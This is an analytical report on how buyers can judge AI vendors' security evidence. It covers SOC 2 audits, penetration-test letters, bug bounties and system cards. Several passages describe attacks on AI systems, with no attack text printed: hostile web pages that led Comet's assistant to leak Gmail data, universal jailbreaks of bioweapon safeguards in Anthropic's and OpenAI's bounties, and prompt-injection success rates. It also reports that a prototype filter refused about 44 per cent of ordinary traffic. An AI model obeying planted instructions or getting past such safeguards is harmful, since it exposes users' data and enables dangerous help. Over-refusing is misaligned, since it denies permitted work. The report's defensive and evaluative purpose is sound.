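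The guidance describes the same pattern, though it does not name Delve. If a firm's reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across engagements, the firm has not responded to each client's risks and the work is "nonconforming", AICPA's term for work that does not meet professional standards. AICPA warns reviewers that one SOC 2 file will often not reveal the problem. If the timetable looks unreasonably short or there are other warning signs, it says reviewers should pick several engagements, often about five, from different partners, and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's.

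A reviewer who reads only one report can't tell that it is a copy of another, but one who compares five might. If half of a firm's reports were copies of one template, five picked at random would include at least two copies about 81 per cent of the time. If only a tenth were copies, that would happen about 8 per cent of the time. Comparing five reports should therefore catch a firm that copies most of its work, but would usually miss one that copies only for the clients who pay it least.

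A firm that fails this comparison is more likely to receive a deficiency in its peer review report, and may have to change its quality checks or have an outsider go over completed work. From June 1, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews of firms with SOC 2 clients and offer help choosing and judging files. In some cases a specialist checks the peer reviewer's conclusion. These measures apply to accounting firms, but not to the software companies that supply their templates. Because peer reviews run on a three-year cycle, the measures may take until 2029 to reach every firm.

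The legal position in late 2026 is less clear. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action after the allegations, but a blog's passing mention is weak evidence of who has sued whom. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026), a vendor's blog post, precisely identifies one case, *Gill v. Mercor.io Corporation*, filed in federal court in Northern California on April 1. The defendant is not Delve but Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, and the plaintiff claims that Mercor failed to maintain basic security. DeepDelver publicly urged the US Securities and Exchange Commission to take an interest. The case against Delve still rests on the leaked files and the group's own account, not on a court's or regulator's findings.

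Buyers may not be able to wait for the allegations to be resolved. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certifications turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable. Several of Delve's well-known clients have already announced that they are moving to its competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

### Checks on a SOC 2 report

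Besides checking that the opinion in its vendor's report is clean, the retailer can check the firm that signed it. American states license accounting firms, so the retailer can look up the firm with the state board and confirm that its name and licence number match, which they did not in one of the leaked drafts. It can also ask the firm for its latest peer review report and ask whether the reviewers looked at any SOC 2 work. An auditor's licence and whether it did the tests matter more than its location, though DeepDelver emphasizes that some auditors have offices in India.

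The tests should fit the vendor. If the vendor sells an AI agent but the description could equally apply to a payroll company, the auditor may not have thought about this particular client. The retailer can pick three or four controls and ask what the auditor would have had to look at to test them. A result that has nothing to do with its control, like the one on insurance, is a good reason to call the auditor.

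A report that lists two late account closures as exceptions, with management's explanation, may be better evidence than one with no exceptions, because it shows that the auditor looked closely enough to find them. A report with no exceptions is not necessarily suspicious, especially if the company is small and had few events to test. But when the auditor could not test a control because nothing had happened, the retailer can often check whether that is true. For example, if the vendor announced a new head of security in June, a report on the second quarter should not include the claim that no key staff changed.

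A large buyer, such as a retailer, probably already has SOC 2 reports from dozens of suppliers. Comparing two from the same audit firm takes an afternoon and is the check most likely to expose the kind of copying that DeepDelver describes. Even if the controls match, the findings about people and incidents shouldn't match every time.

Timing is the easiest thing to check. A Type 2 report covering three months of work takes at least three months to produce, so a vendor that promises one within days of signing up has either misunderstood the product or already had its controls running. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests asking what has changed since the auditor finished, such as new infrastructure, suppliers or security staff. For LiteLLM's new report, a buyer should check whether the period includes March 24 or October 21, and what the auditor wrote about the controls that failed on those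 days.

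## Penetration-test letters from Sophos and Salesforce

The penetration-test letter in the retailer's bundle should be more direct evidence of security than the SOC 2 report, because a penetration tester tries to break in, while a SOC 2 auditor checks whether the company follows its own rules. But these letters vary widely in how much of the result they include. Sophos, a British security company, publishes letters with dates, targets and the number of flaws at each level of severity. Salesforce publishes summaries without details of the findings and refers readers to its SOC 2 report for how it deals with them.

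### One Sophos letter, line by line

*Letter of Attestation* (Chell, 2025) confirms that Sophos hired the British testing firm MDSec to examine Sophos Central, the web console customers use to manage their Sophos products. The letter is less than two pages long.

MDSec gives the target as Central's web application and its API, the interface through which other programs use it, and does not mention the cloud accounts behind them. MDSec had tested another Sophos product, Factory, about nine months earlier, and *Letter of Attestation* (Chell, 2024) reported 30 findings from that test. Only six came from the web application and API, and the other 24 from the cloud account and the system that runs the software on it. Central's total of ten might have been a good deal higher if MDSec had tested the same layers there.

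The test ran from November 11, 2024 to January 7, 2025. That is 58 calendar days, or about 39 without weekends and English public holidays, but the letter doesn't give the time MDSec actually worked, which could be anything from a few days to several months. Start and end dates can make a test look bigger or smaller than it was. In Intigriti's *Letter of Attestation* (2024), a fictional sample, the test window is 25 days but the testing takes 80 hours, or ten days for one person. For *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), six consultants from the firm Trail of Bits did 12 weeks of work in four calendar weeks.

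The testers worked on the production environment, the live system that customers use. This makes the letter stronger evidence, because a test copy may have different settings. However, testers may avoid attacks that could interrupt a live service.

MDSec found three medium-risk flaws, two low-risk ones, and none rated high or critical. It also made five informational observations, which usually carry little or no risk by themselves. The letter doesn't define these levels, but GuidePoint Security's *ContractPod Technologies Inc. Application Security Assessment* (2024), a letter about a contract-software company's AI assistant called Copilot, does. On GuidePoint's scale, a medium flaw may well affect individual users but is unlikely to lead to data loss.

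Definitions matter because firms rate the same system differently. Trail of Bits and NCC Group both reviewed WhatsApp's AI service in the first half of 2025. Hess and colleagues, at Trail of Bits, rated eight of their findings high, while the highest rating in NCC Group's *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) is medium. Both teams apparently noticed that approvals for old versions of the software never expired. This was one of NCC Group's three most serious findings, but Trail of Bits rated it informational. Sophos's two zeros mean that MDSec rated nothing high or critical, and another firm might have disagreed.

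MDSec also doesn't state in the letter whether it counted the flaws before or after Sophos fixed them. It mentions that its full report contained repair steps that "should be followed", which suggests it counted them before. If so, Sophos may have since fixed the three medium flaws, but the letter doesn't confirm this.

GuidePoint's letter shows how easily a firm can settle this. It gives the number of findings at each stage: eight originally, four after a first retest on December 1, 2023, and none after a second on January 2, 2024. The extra detail also lets a reader spot a discrepancy that "all findings remediated" alone would have hidden. GuidePoint counts two medium and six low findings, but lists only two medium, four low and one informational. It names six flaws that it retested, and doesn't mark the informational one as fixed. This may be a clerical error, and a customer could clear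 it up with one email.

MDSec cautions that its results apply to "a specific point in time" and are not an endorsement of the platform's future security. That is reasonable, since Sophos can change Central the day after a test. The letter doesn't identify a software version, so a buyer in December 2026 should ask for a more recent letter.

Sharon Chell, a business development manager, signed the letter, which does not name the testers. A buyer with a technical question therefore has no obvious person to call, though neither fact is suspicious. Another letter on Sophos's website, Pen Test Partners' *Attestation of Penetration Testing of ZTNA Solution Security Review* (2025), names two technical consultants. It also reports a high-risk flaw, so Sophos does not publish only flattering letters.

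The most important omission from the letter on Central is probably the number of days MDSec worked. The two zeros are the most reassuring part of the letter, but their value depends on how hard MDSec looked. Two days without a serious finding would be weak evidence, and forty would be much better. The next most important omission is what happened to the three medium flaws, which matters less because Sophos at least knows about them.

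### Where Salesforce sends its readers

Salesforce has a public page for the latest test of its Agentforce agents. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* states that it "does not contain details of vulnerabilities or findings" and is only meant to show which tests took place and what they covered. The company's *External Security Assessments* applies the same restriction to summaries for Slack, Tableau and other products.

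A vendor could publish such a summary whatever the testers found, so it is evidence that somebody tested the product, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about the results. The scope is still worth reading. Salesforce last updated the Agentforce summary on November 3, 2026, eleven weeks after it finished fixing the flaw Zenity had reported. The retailer would want to know whether the testers now submit hostile text through public web forms.

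Salesforce also arranges a full retest of its main services 12 months after the original test, which Sophos's letters don't commit to. Its tests of suppliers can be more than a year old. In July 2025, the latest test listed on Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* page for OpenAI had taken place over five days in December 2023. Many large customers expect a new test at least once a year, according to Packetlabs.

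Salesforce points to its SOC 2 report for how it handles findings. Its *SOC 2 Report* page lists web application security assessments and vulnerability management among the subjects covered. Each report covers six months, so the retailer would need the one for the right period. An earlier version of the Agentforce summary is dated October 13, 2025, near the end of one period, so Salesforce probably made many of the repairs in the next, which ran to April 2026. The Zenity fix falls in the period from May to October 2026. If Salesforce keeps to its usual timetable, that report will come out in December.

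For such a report, an auditor can check whether the vendor fixed a sample of its flaws on time. This is useful because a penetration-test letter covers one test, while the auditor looks at months of routine work. But Salesforce has many products, and the sample might not include any flaws in Agentforce.

The auditor also judges the repairs against the vendor's own policy. Salesforce writes that it resolves vulnerabilities "in accordance with corporate policy and industry best practice", and a policy can allow managers to accept a risk and leave a flaw in place. Companies do this for good reasons, such as when a repair would cost far more than the flaw could. Bakos Lang and colleagues recorded four findings in WhatsApp's service, three low-risk and one informational, for which Meta accepted the risk. An auditor could correctly conclude that such a process worked even though all four flaws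 remained.

ContractPod, the maker of Copilot, has both kinds of document on its website. ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 2* (2024) covers October 2023 to September 2024, a period that includes GuidePoint's test and both retests. In the auditor's opinion, the company's controls worked over the year, but that opinion doesn't cover GuidePoint's eight findings. GuidePoint's three rows of numbers are better evidence about those. The SOC 2 report is more useful for learning what ContractPod did in the nine months after GuidePoint finished.

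If an auditor finds that a company fixed some flaws late, management may add an explanation, which the auditor doesn't necessarily check. CDCK (2026), the company behind the forum software Discourse, notes in its Type 2 report that management's responses to exceptions were outside the examination. If management says in such a response that the problem is now solved, readers have only the company's word for it.

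### A published test of an AI browser

Few vendors let a testing firm write publicly about an AI product. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, let Trail of Bits write about Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can read pages and act on the user's behalf. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit that Perplexity paid for in April 2025, before it launched the browser.

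The testers first mapped how data could move between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers through the assistant's tools. They then tried to manipulate the assistant with hostile web pages and found four techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail account. Trail of Bits recommends that developers keep outside content separate from instructions, give agents as few permissions as possible and test regularly for prompt injection.

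Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, credits Trail of Bits with helping to "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits published its account ten months after the audit, and the delay protected users while the problems were fresh. The account is much more informative about AI than the Sophos letters because it describes what kind of attack worked and what was at stake. But it contains less in other respects. It omits the number of days worked, severity ratings and any retest results, so the claim that the gaps were closed comes only from Perplexity.

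Other researchers found another prompt injection flaw in Comet in August 2025, which they describe in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*. The browser may have changed after April, and Perplexity could have closed the four routes Trail of Bits found while another remained open, so the new flaw doesn't show that either company did poor work. But a buyer who had read only that an expert firm had tested the browser and the vendor had closed the gaps would probably have been too confident in its security.

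### What an ordinary letter omits about AI

GuidePoint's letter is a good example of an ordinary letter about an AI product because it is thorough by the usual standards. It includes definitions, retests, limits and even the names of the flaws. The table compares it with the account of Comet on five questions the retailer would have about an agent.

| Question | GuidePoint Security on Copilot | Trail of Bits on Comet |
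|---|---|---|
| Which model, and which version? | No model; the application's version is "Unknown" | Not given |
| Which tools could the AI use? | Not given | Fetching web pages, controlling the browser, searching its history |
| What did it have permission to do? | Only the human test accounts' role, "Standard User" | Act on websites where the user was logged in |
| Did the testers plant hostile text for the AI to read? | Not among the listed checks | Yes, this was the main test |
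| How many attempts did they make, and how many worked? | Not given | Not given |

GuidePoint lists dozens of checks, such as whether a session ends when the user logs out. All are standard for web software, and none mentions a language model. The list isn't exhaustive, so the testers may have run other checks. A flaw in an AI product's login system is still worth finding. But GuidePoint based its verdict of "Minimal" risk on the flaws it looked for, and a buyer could easily mistake it for a verdict on the assistant.

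Which version was tested matters more for AI than for most software, because a vendor can replace the model behind an agent without changing anything the customer sees. Different tricks may work on the new model. GuidePoint also tested a separate copy of Copilot, so a customer can't be sure that the live product was running the same model even at the time of the test.

A fuller report can contain the answers to most of these questions. Bakos Lang and colleagues name the model that summarises WhatsApp messages, Llama 3 8B Instruct. They reviewed Meta's instructions to it and considered what hostile messages in a chat could make it do. They concluded that prompt injection could at worst produce an incorrect summary, because the model has no access to sensitive functions. This seems inconsistent with one of their findings, whose title refers to getting a conversation out through prompt injection,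 but a reader of the full report can see both passages and ask about them. In any case, the retailer shouldn't apply that conclusion to its refund agent, which has the kind of access that the WhatsApp model lacks.

Testers of ordinary software are least used to considering how many times an attack was tried. An attack on a conventional web flaw usually has the same result each time, so one success proves that the flaw exists, and one repeat after a repair shows whether the repair works. A language model can give different answers to the same text, and small changes to the text can also affect the answer. Trail of Bits found that correcting minor errors in one of its test pages made the attack fail.

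If a hostile message fools the retailer's agent once in every 50 attempts, a tester who tries it once will miss the problem 98 per cent of the time. A tester who tries it 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). An attacker can send the message as often as the system allows. A letter with "0 findings after retest" could be accurate and still mean very little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts.

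### Why testers keep letters short

Short letters are practical as well as less likely to help attackers. Packetlabs says vendors get so many requests for proof of testing that they can't send everyone a full report. Short letters also help protect the testing firm's reputation, because they give clients fewer claims to exaggerate. In a comment on the security site DShield, Lenny Zeltser warns that a testing firm may be careful about how clients use its brand to "vouch" for their security, and may not let them name it at all.

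Letters also help vendors sell. Johnson (2020), in *What is an Attestation Letter?*, writes that a testing firm provides one "to publicly validate that the organization performed well". A sample from Johnson's firm, Secure Ideas' *Security Attestation Letter* (2020), reports flaws in a fictional client's application without giving their number or severity, but still rates its security controls "above the standards" for such software. A client that did badly has little reason to show anyone its letter, so buyers will tend to see the favorable ones.

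Security is a convincing reason to withhold the details of an attack and serious flaws that are still open. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of days worked, the meaning of "medium" or the share of flaws the vendor has fixed, because these would not help an attacker much. Packetlabs itself thinks a letter should make clear whether the client has addressed the issues, but MDSec's letter on Central does not.

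Meta went much further and published both reports on WhatsApp's AI service in full. Hess and colleagues found that Meta had resolved 16 of their 28 findings, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved, none of them rated above low severity. Their report includes Meta's responses to the findings it had not fully resolved. Meta had an unusual incentive to publish, since it wants users to believe that even its own engineers can't read their messages. A small vendor might gain little from releasing more than 100 pages about its software.

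Publishing a report can also attract unfavorable coverage. CyberInsider (2026) began its story on the Trail of Bits report with "multiple high-risk vulnerabilities that could have exposed user messages". Salesforce's summaries are unlikely to produce a story like that. CyberInsider also wrote that Meta had addressed all the issues before release, which is hard to reconcile with eight unresolved findings unless "addressed" includes deciding not to fix them. Even a favorable summary can omit details a careful buyer needs, though in this case anyone can check the report.

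A vendor can add these details to a letter without releasing a 100-page report. MDSec could have given the days worked and the status of the three medium-severity flaws in two lines. A letter about an AI agent would need perhaps three more, for the model version, the agent's permissions and the number of hostile attempts. The retailer can ask its vendor for those five lines without asking for the full report, and a vendor with good answers has little reason to refuse.

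## Bug bounty results for AI safeguards: Anthropic and OpenAI

Most bug bounty pages don't give the number of people who tried, whereas a buyer with a penetration-test letter can at least ask how many days the testers worked. Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered money to anyone on an approved list who can get past the safeguards that stop their models from helping with biological or chemical weapons. In 2025 Anthropic published how hard people had tried and how often they had succeeded, while OpenAI's announcements give only the prizes and the rules.

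### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic was testing its constitutional classifiers, filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. It trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every dangerous question in a field.

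*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a two-month bounty that Anthropic ran through the bug bounty company HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and gave them ten forbidden questions. It offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten the model answered. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

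No participant in Anthropic's bug bounty got the model to answer all ten questions. Of the 113 reports, nine got more than six answers. When the researchers required as much detail as a model without safeguards gives, no report got more than five. Anthropic still paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 to participants for answering surveys about the hours they worked.

The filter in this test was a prototype that refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Blocking that much makes it easier to stop dangerous requests, but Anthropic could not have sold a product with such a filter.

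In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one.

The table adds a later round of tests on a new version of the filters, from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

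| | Bounty | Public challenge | Tests of the newer filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated hours of effort | 4,720 | 3,700 | More than 1,700 |
| Volume | 113 reports | More than 300,000 chats | 198,000 attempts |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline | None |
| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 | Not given |

The bounty tested filters on a model from June 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the safeguards on Anthropic's current models.

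### What the effort figures are good for

An outsider who knows the hours spent and the number of successes can compare the tests. The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At the same rate, the bounty's 4,720 hours would produce 1.3 on average, and none about 28 per cent of the time (e^−1.28). The bounty's result of zero universal jailbreaks is therefore compatible with a filter no stronger than the one that failed in the challenge.

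This calculation is rough because it assumes that successes arrive randomly at a steady rate, but attackers learn as they go, and the two tests used different questions. The hours are also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated a range of 3,242 to 7,417 hours from usage logs and participants' own reports, and warned that the method may overstate the effort.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham 2026), which covers the newer filters, reports that no attack got answers to all eight target questions in the detail an undefended model would give. But at the challenge's success rate, there would be a 63 per cent chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of testing, so that result alone is little evidence of improvement. Anthropic's better argument is that the testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of any method it has tried. It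 doesn't give the other rates alongside this claim or explain what counts as high-risk.

The success rate also depends on what counts as a success. Counting everyone who passed all eight levels of the challenge gives a rate of one in 925 hours, four times as high. Willison (2025), a software developer, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because a method that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's reason is that making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with most of them. That is a sensible reason to care most about universal jailbreaks, but readers should still look for partial results, which Sharma and colleagues report.

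One bounty report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how it had installed the filter, rather than a weakness in the filter itself, and did not count it. Leaving it out is fair in a paper about the filter, but the mistake was still a failure for someone who wants to know whether the whole system was safe.

The participant counts also need careful reading. Anthropic invited 405 people to the bounty, but fewer than half were active, which it defines as making at least 15 requests and being blocked at least three times. For the challenge, it reports 339 participants, the same number that passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who tried but did not pass it.

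Anthropic paid $95,000 in the test where nobody succeeded and $55,000 in the one where somebody did, so readers who saw only the payouts would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion. The number of reports is no more informative, since "113 reports closed" could mean that testers found 113 vulnerabilities or none.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI began a similar series in July 2025, offering $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to ten biology and chemistry questions and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts (OpenAI, 2025). It repeated the offer for GPT-5 in August. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize but reduced the number of questions to five.

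People joined by invitation or application. OpenAI invited people from a vetted list and looked for experience in AI red-teaming (attacking a system to test it), security or biosafety. In each of the three rounds, a non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. On its face, the agreement barred participants from saying that they had won, or that they had given up after an hour, without OpenAI's permission.

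In July 2026 OpenAI turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement doesn't include the number of participants, hours or successes from the earlier rounds. OpenAI promises to tell its researchers about future changes in scope, but doesn't promise to tell the public.

The April prize was for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. In July, OpenAI doubled the reward for that model as well, which is weak evidence that nobody had won by then. OpenAI may instead have decided to pay more than once.

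OpenAI has good reasons for some of this secrecy. A working method for getting help with biological weapons should not be published, and researchers do sometimes post jailbreaks on social media. Even announcing that someone had succeeded could encourage attackers before OpenAI fixed the vulnerability. As with penetration-test letters, the case for secrecy is much weaker for figures on effort, or for successes that OpenAI has since addressed. Anthropic released figures on effort for the same kind of test.

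Under the agreement, participants would be silent whether or not they had broken the safeguards, so an outsider can infer almost nothing from the lack of public reports of a successful attack.

### Why a bounty may produce few reports

A bounty may produce no successful attacks because the system is strong or because few people tried to break it, and the vendor will prefer the first explanation. If ten people each spend five hours on a system that takes an average of 3,700 hours to break, like the one in Anthropic's challenge, they will find nothing about 99 per cent of the time. If the system is ten times weaker, they will still find nothing 87 per cent of the time. The vendor could announce "no successful attacks" in either case. Over the 4,720 hours spent on Anthropic's bounty, testers would almost certainly have broken the weaker system.

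Low rewards can have the same effect. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per hour of effort, which is poor pay for an expert, although some participants may have enjoyed the puzzle or hoped for the full $15,000. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks with more incentive, since they were paid once an answer was half as detailed as an unguarded model's. In the public challenge, Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, and the successes came on the sixth and seventh. The prizes may have helped, or participants may just have needed the time.

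The rules can also exclude attacks that would work elsewhere. The heise online article *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* reports that the GPT-5.5 bounty covered the model only in Codex Desktop, one of several products that offer it. Confidentiality may also deter skilled people, such as academics who need to publish.

If a vendor cites a bug bounty that produced few or no findings, a retailer should ask how many people took part, how many hours they spent, and what would have earned them a reward. The vendor may not know the hours, but it should know how many people signed up and whether it would have paid for a hostile message that fooled the agent.

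### Which flaws a programme accepts

Most bounties began as programmes for ordinary software flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, and it is often unclear whether they also cover a model that misbehaves. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that even experienced AI researchers struggled to work out where to send a report. The table shows some of the differences between these systems and adds OpenAI's biology bounty, which they did not survey.

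| Where the report goes | Whose systems | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HackerOne form | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI's Bugcrowd form | OpenAI's | Vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | OpenAI's | Safety incidents |
| Google's AI programme | Google's | Vulnerabilities, including three of four kinds of prompt attack |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | OpenAI's | Universal jailbreaks of a fixed set of questions |
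| AI Incident Database | Anyone's | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents |

Google sends complaints about harmful content to a separate channel. OpenAI has both a Safety Bug Bounty and a Security Bug Bounty, and Longpre and colleagues note that several of its reporting options may cover the same problem. Anthropic has taken a broader approach to one narrow subject, universal jailbreaks for biological threats. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), it invites reports of jailbreaks that people find on public forums, as well as those they discover themselves.

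The biology bounties are mostly irrelevant to the retailer, because a refund agent is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. A bigger concern is a customer's message that makes the agent reveal someone else's order. A researcher who finds this flaw could report it to the vendor, which might blame the model. The model's developer might reply that the vendor gave the agent too much access. Both would be partly right, and the flaw could go unfixed while they disagree.

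Some flaws fit no bounty. If the agent treats customers who write in poor English worse than others, that is neither a break-in nor a universal jailbreak. The researcher can report it to a public incident database, but the people who run the database can't fix the agent. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same attack might work on several models. Nine of the 12 systems allow public disclosure, so the person who found the flaw is often left to tell everyone else.

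Their proposed remedy, FLARE-AI, is an open-source form for reporting every kind of flaw, following the broad definition in Longpre's earlier work from 2025. Someone reporting a flaw fills it in once and can send it to several developers, security agencies and databases. The US security coordinator CERT, the nonprofit MITRE and the AI platform Hugging Face helped make this possible. The researchers tested early versions with people who had real flaws to report, but they haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form doesn't require recipients to publish the reports.

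### A public ledger of other people's flaws

Anthropic publishes a detailed record of security flaws that its models find in other people's software. The models search open-source programs such as LibreOffice and Wireshark, partly through an effort called Project Glasswing, and Anthropic reports the flaws to the programs' maintainers. The policy behind the record, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, does not generally cover flaws that outsiders report in Anthropic's own systems. The record is therefore not evidence about whether Claude's safeguards work, though it is a good example of what outsiders can do with a public list.

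By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had identified 37,966 suspected flaws, counted before anyone had checked them (Anthropic, 2026). It had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched. Its ledger had 7,349 entries, each with a status, so anyone could count them.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. Another 193 were awaiting a report, and the rest were duplicates or withdrawn. Garrity writes in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since early September but only 15 fixes.

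The German site KIberblick checked these numbers against Anthropic's. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, while only 217 have the status "fixed" in the ledger. About 12 per cent of reported flaws have a fix by Anthropic's count, compared with about 4 per cent of valid ledger entries by VulnCheck's. Most were still open on either count, but many of the reports were recent and patches take time. KIberblick points out that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, but KIberblick isn't disinterested either, since it runs its own AI search for flaws.

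They also disagree about Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of findings are real. Garrity doubts it because there were many duplicates and withdrawals. But Anthropic openly counts duplicates as real, and the figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, about a sixth of the total, so it can't be applied to the rest. Anthropic has sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, and *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human review as the bottleneck. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, rejected 19 of the 34 Anthropic reports he assessed in one batch.

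Public numbers also make it easier to catch mistakes in the coverage. Poireault's article gives the 4,866 unfixed flaws as almost 13 per cent of the 5,276 valid entries, but they are 92 per cent of those entries and 13 per cent of all 37,966 candidates. In June, VulnCheck had noticed that some patches in the ledger were older than Anthropic's reports, so the maintainers may have found those flaws without its help. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after finding duplicates.

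The ledger does all this without revealing unfixed flaws. For each entry, Anthropic first publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but any change to the description would produce a different hash. So when Anthropic later releases the description, readers can check that it matches the hash. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, even if it withdraws the finding.

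OpenAI could do something similar for its biology bounty by publishing a hash of the description of each successful attack and keeping the description itself sealed for as long as necessary. Readers could then count the listed successes, and an independent expert with access to the descriptions could confirm that OpenAI hadn't rewritten them. Readers would still have to trust OpenAI to list every success, because the hashes wouldn't show whether any had been left out.

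## System cards for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

A system card can include the facts about effort and method that letters and bounty pages leave out. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked how many of those facts appeared in the chemical and biological weapons sections of three system cards from spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These cards were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no card for their main model, or too little about these weapons to compare.

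### The STREAM checklist

The three researchers scored the cards against STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped write. STREAM came out after the cards, so the developers couldn't have followed it. Its first version covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method, so it leaves out some of the evidence in the cards. For Claude 4, Anthropic also ran trials of how much the model helped people with a weapons-related task, and had experts test whether it would give dangerous help.

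| Part of STREAM | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger in question, a sample question, and the results that would show the ability is present or absent |
| Test and marking | The number and type of questions, who or what marked the answers, and how the marking was checked |
| Elicitation (the effort to get the model's best performance) | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts and tools |
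| Results | Average or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and scores under other conditions |
| Comparison | How human experts did and who they were, or another yardstick |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, the time for review before release, and any disagreements |

There are 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so at most 23 apply to any one test. A card partly met a criterion if it had the minimum in STREAM's scoring guide, and fully met it if it also had most of the extra detail. Two of the three researchers scored most of the tests separately, then all three discussed the results and voted on the few remaining disagreements. Only one researcher did the first scoring of Google's card, for lack of time. The researchers also sent their judgments to the companies and considered any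 objections.

If a developer withheld a detail for security reasons, the researchers still gave credit when an outside party vouched for it. This rule seems sensible because it lets developers score well without publishing anything dangerous.

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best score was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. The scores measure how much each company disclosed about its tests, so they don't rank the models by safety or the tests by quality, and Google may have tested Gemini well but written little about it.

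The developers could have improved a lot by copying one another. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of them, and at least one developer fully met eight of those. Google was the only one to give confidence intervals for its score on a virology test, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic gave. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark. OpenAI explained clearly how it had changed a test on laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

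None of the three cards met the other seven criteria. The most important omissions were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Sample questions matter most when a test is private. Anthropic's card includes a private test of 33 questions on "biological weapons", and without samples readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something. With only 33 questions, a score of 80 per cent would also have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 33)).

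Developers have reasons for these omissions. A sample question could help an attacker, or could end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. Elicitation methods may be commercially valuable as well as dangerous. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single question with the pathogen's name blacked out, as OpenAI did in 2024, and letting an independent party check the elicitation and vouch for it. Security is a weak reason to withhold even an outline of what would have changed the developer's mind, just as it is a weak reason to withhold the number of days worked on a penetration test.

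### What a score of 59 per cent means

OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. OpenAI's older model o1 had the same score, so readers could easily conclude that o3 was no better at this work.

OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. The single-answer version may have been too easy to show a difference between the two models. OpenAI named the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, but readers could not tell how much the format mattered.

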